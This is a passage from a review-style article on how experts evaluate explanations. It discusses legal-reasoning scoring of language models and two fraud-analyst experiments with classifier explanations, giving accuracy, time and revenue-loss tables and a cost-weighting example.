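In other legal studies, people with legal training score the reasoning itself. This makes more sense in law than in fraud detection, because a court has to give reasons as part of its decision. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026), three senior law students scored GPT-5.4's analyses of 22 freedom-of-expression cases while able to see the European Court of Human Rights' own reasoning. Giving the model an expert's step-by-step instructions raised the average score for comprehensiveness from 3.95 to 4.45 out of 5, but the number of correctly predicted rulings went from 18 to 17.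 Predicting a violation every time would also have got 17 right. However, 22 cases are too few to detect a modest improvement in predictions.

The wording of the questions matters here too. *An Explicit Syllogistic Legal Reasoning Framework for Large Language Models* (2025) asked raters whether a response inspired enough trust, including by using legal knowledge and cases "to demonstrate a high level of professionalism". A polished answer that misapplied a precedent could score well on this question. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (2025) used more concrete questions, asking seven licensed Korean lawyers to check whether a model's reasoning had covered each of 300 legal issues and reached the correct conclusion on it.

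### Three fraud analysts and two conclusions

The two fraud experiments tested explanations of a classifier, not a language model. The classifier combined many decision trees into a fraud score. Three standard methods, LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter, generated the explanations, each of which listed the six factors that had raised or lowered the score most. The results therefore don't show how analysts would react to a paragraph of reasoning, but they are still useful because professional analysts reviewed real payments whose outcomes were known.

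In *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), Jesus, Bento and colleagues gave three analysts payments that a fraud classifier was unsure about. Half of the payments were fraudulent. The analysts first saw only the payment details, then the details with the classifier's score, and finally the details with the score and an explanation.

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, repeated the exercise with the same three analysts and payments they had not seen. This time, as in the analysts' real work, 15% of the payments were fraudulent and analysts could pass suspicious ones to a senior colleague. The researchers also added two kinds of fake explanation. One listed random factors, and the other listed irrelevant ones, such as the last digits of an internet address.

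| Analysts saw | Accuracy, 2021 | Time, 2021 | Accuracy, 2022 | Time, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Details only | 62.0% | 60 s | 76.6% | 79 s |
| Details and score | 51.0% | 45 s | 82.2% | 51 s |
| Details, score and explanation | 56.5–59.7% | 43–50 s | 80.9–83.2% | 58–67 s |

In the 2021 study, the score seemed to make analysts faster but less accurate, and explanations seemed to recover some of the lost accuracy. Jesus and colleagues report that none of the three explanation methods differed significantly from the score alone, contrary to Amarasinghe and colleagues' statement that the study found a significant gain in accuracy from explanations. In the 2022 study, analysts were faster and more accurate with the score, while explanations slowed them down and added no benefit.

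The difference in the share of fraud explains part of the change. Analysts approved most payments in both studies, which leads to many errors when half are fraudulent but few when 15% are. At the 2021 error rates, accuracy on a queue with 15% fraud would be about 77% with details only, 72% with the score and 78% to 80% with explanations. Details alone would no longer give the highest accuracy, but the score would still seem to reduce it. The rest of the reversal must have other causes, such as practice, different expectations about how common fraud was, or chance. The drop from 62% to 51% was itself not very certain (p = 0.08).

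The time saved in 2022 also depends on Amarasinghe and colleagues' assumption that passing a payment to a senior colleague adds ten minutes. With the score, analysts passed on 2.2% of payments instead of 5.9%, which accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds saved.

Analysts' ratings did not reliably predict how well they decided. In the 2022 experiment, they were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score and 36% with LIME explanations, but their decisions were no better with LIME. They could recognise the fake explanations as bad, rating them much lower than the real ones, but performed about as well with both. The ratings were also inconsistent between studies, since the same analysts had liked LIME least in 2021. The 2022 experiment showed the conditions in a fixed order and confidence rose as it went on, so some of LIME's high rating may reflect practice.

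The second study had 500 payments per condition, enough to estimate these three analysts' performance fairly well, but more payments would not show how other analysts would react. Larger companies could recruit more analysts, or several companies could run the same experiment and pool the results.

### When higher accuracy costs more

Amarasinghe and colleagues used the share of possible revenue lost to wrong decisions as their main outcome instead of accuracy. They estimated that a missed fraud costs three times the value of the payment, including surcharges and the risk of attracting more fraud, and that blocking a genuine payment costs 0.8 times its value. The second estimate assumes a 50% chance of losing the sale and a 10% chance of losing the customer's future purchases, worth three times the payment (0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.8).

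Suppose analysts review 1,000 payments of $100 each, and 150 are fraudulent. Each missed fraud costs $300 and each blocked genuine payment costs $80. The 850 genuine payments are worth $400 each, including future purchases, so the possible revenue is $340,000. The first two rows of the table use the error rates from the 2022 study, and the third is for an analyst who approves every payment.

| Analysts' method | Frauds missed | Genuine payments blocked | Accuracy | Cost | Revenue lost |
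|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With score | 76 | 102 | 82.2% | $30,960 | 9.1% |
| With score and LIME | 92 | 68 | 84.0% | $33,040 | 9.7% |
| Approve everything | 150 | 0 | 85.0% | $45,000 | 13.2% |

The ranking by cost is the reverse of the ranking by accuracy. Approving everything catches no fraud, but it is the most accurate method here and would also have beaten the published accuracy in every condition of the study.

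In the real data, the analysts lost 8.9% of possible revenue with the score and 11.6% with LIME. The gap is probably wider than in the example because real payments vary in size and the analysts missed some expensive frauds. But the gap was not statistically significant, so the study does not show that LIME reduces revenue.

The ranking also depends on the weights, which the researchers set after the experiment with the analysts' advice. In the example, LIME leads to 16 more missed frauds and 34 fewer blocked payments, so it would be cheaper if a missed fraud cost less than about 2.1 times as much as a blocked payment. The researchers' weights imply a ratio of 3.75. Retailers with thin margins and those with impatient customers could reasonably choose different displays from the same results. Studies of language-model explanations should therefore report both kinds of error separately, with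 the value of the payments involved, so that each company can apply its own costs.
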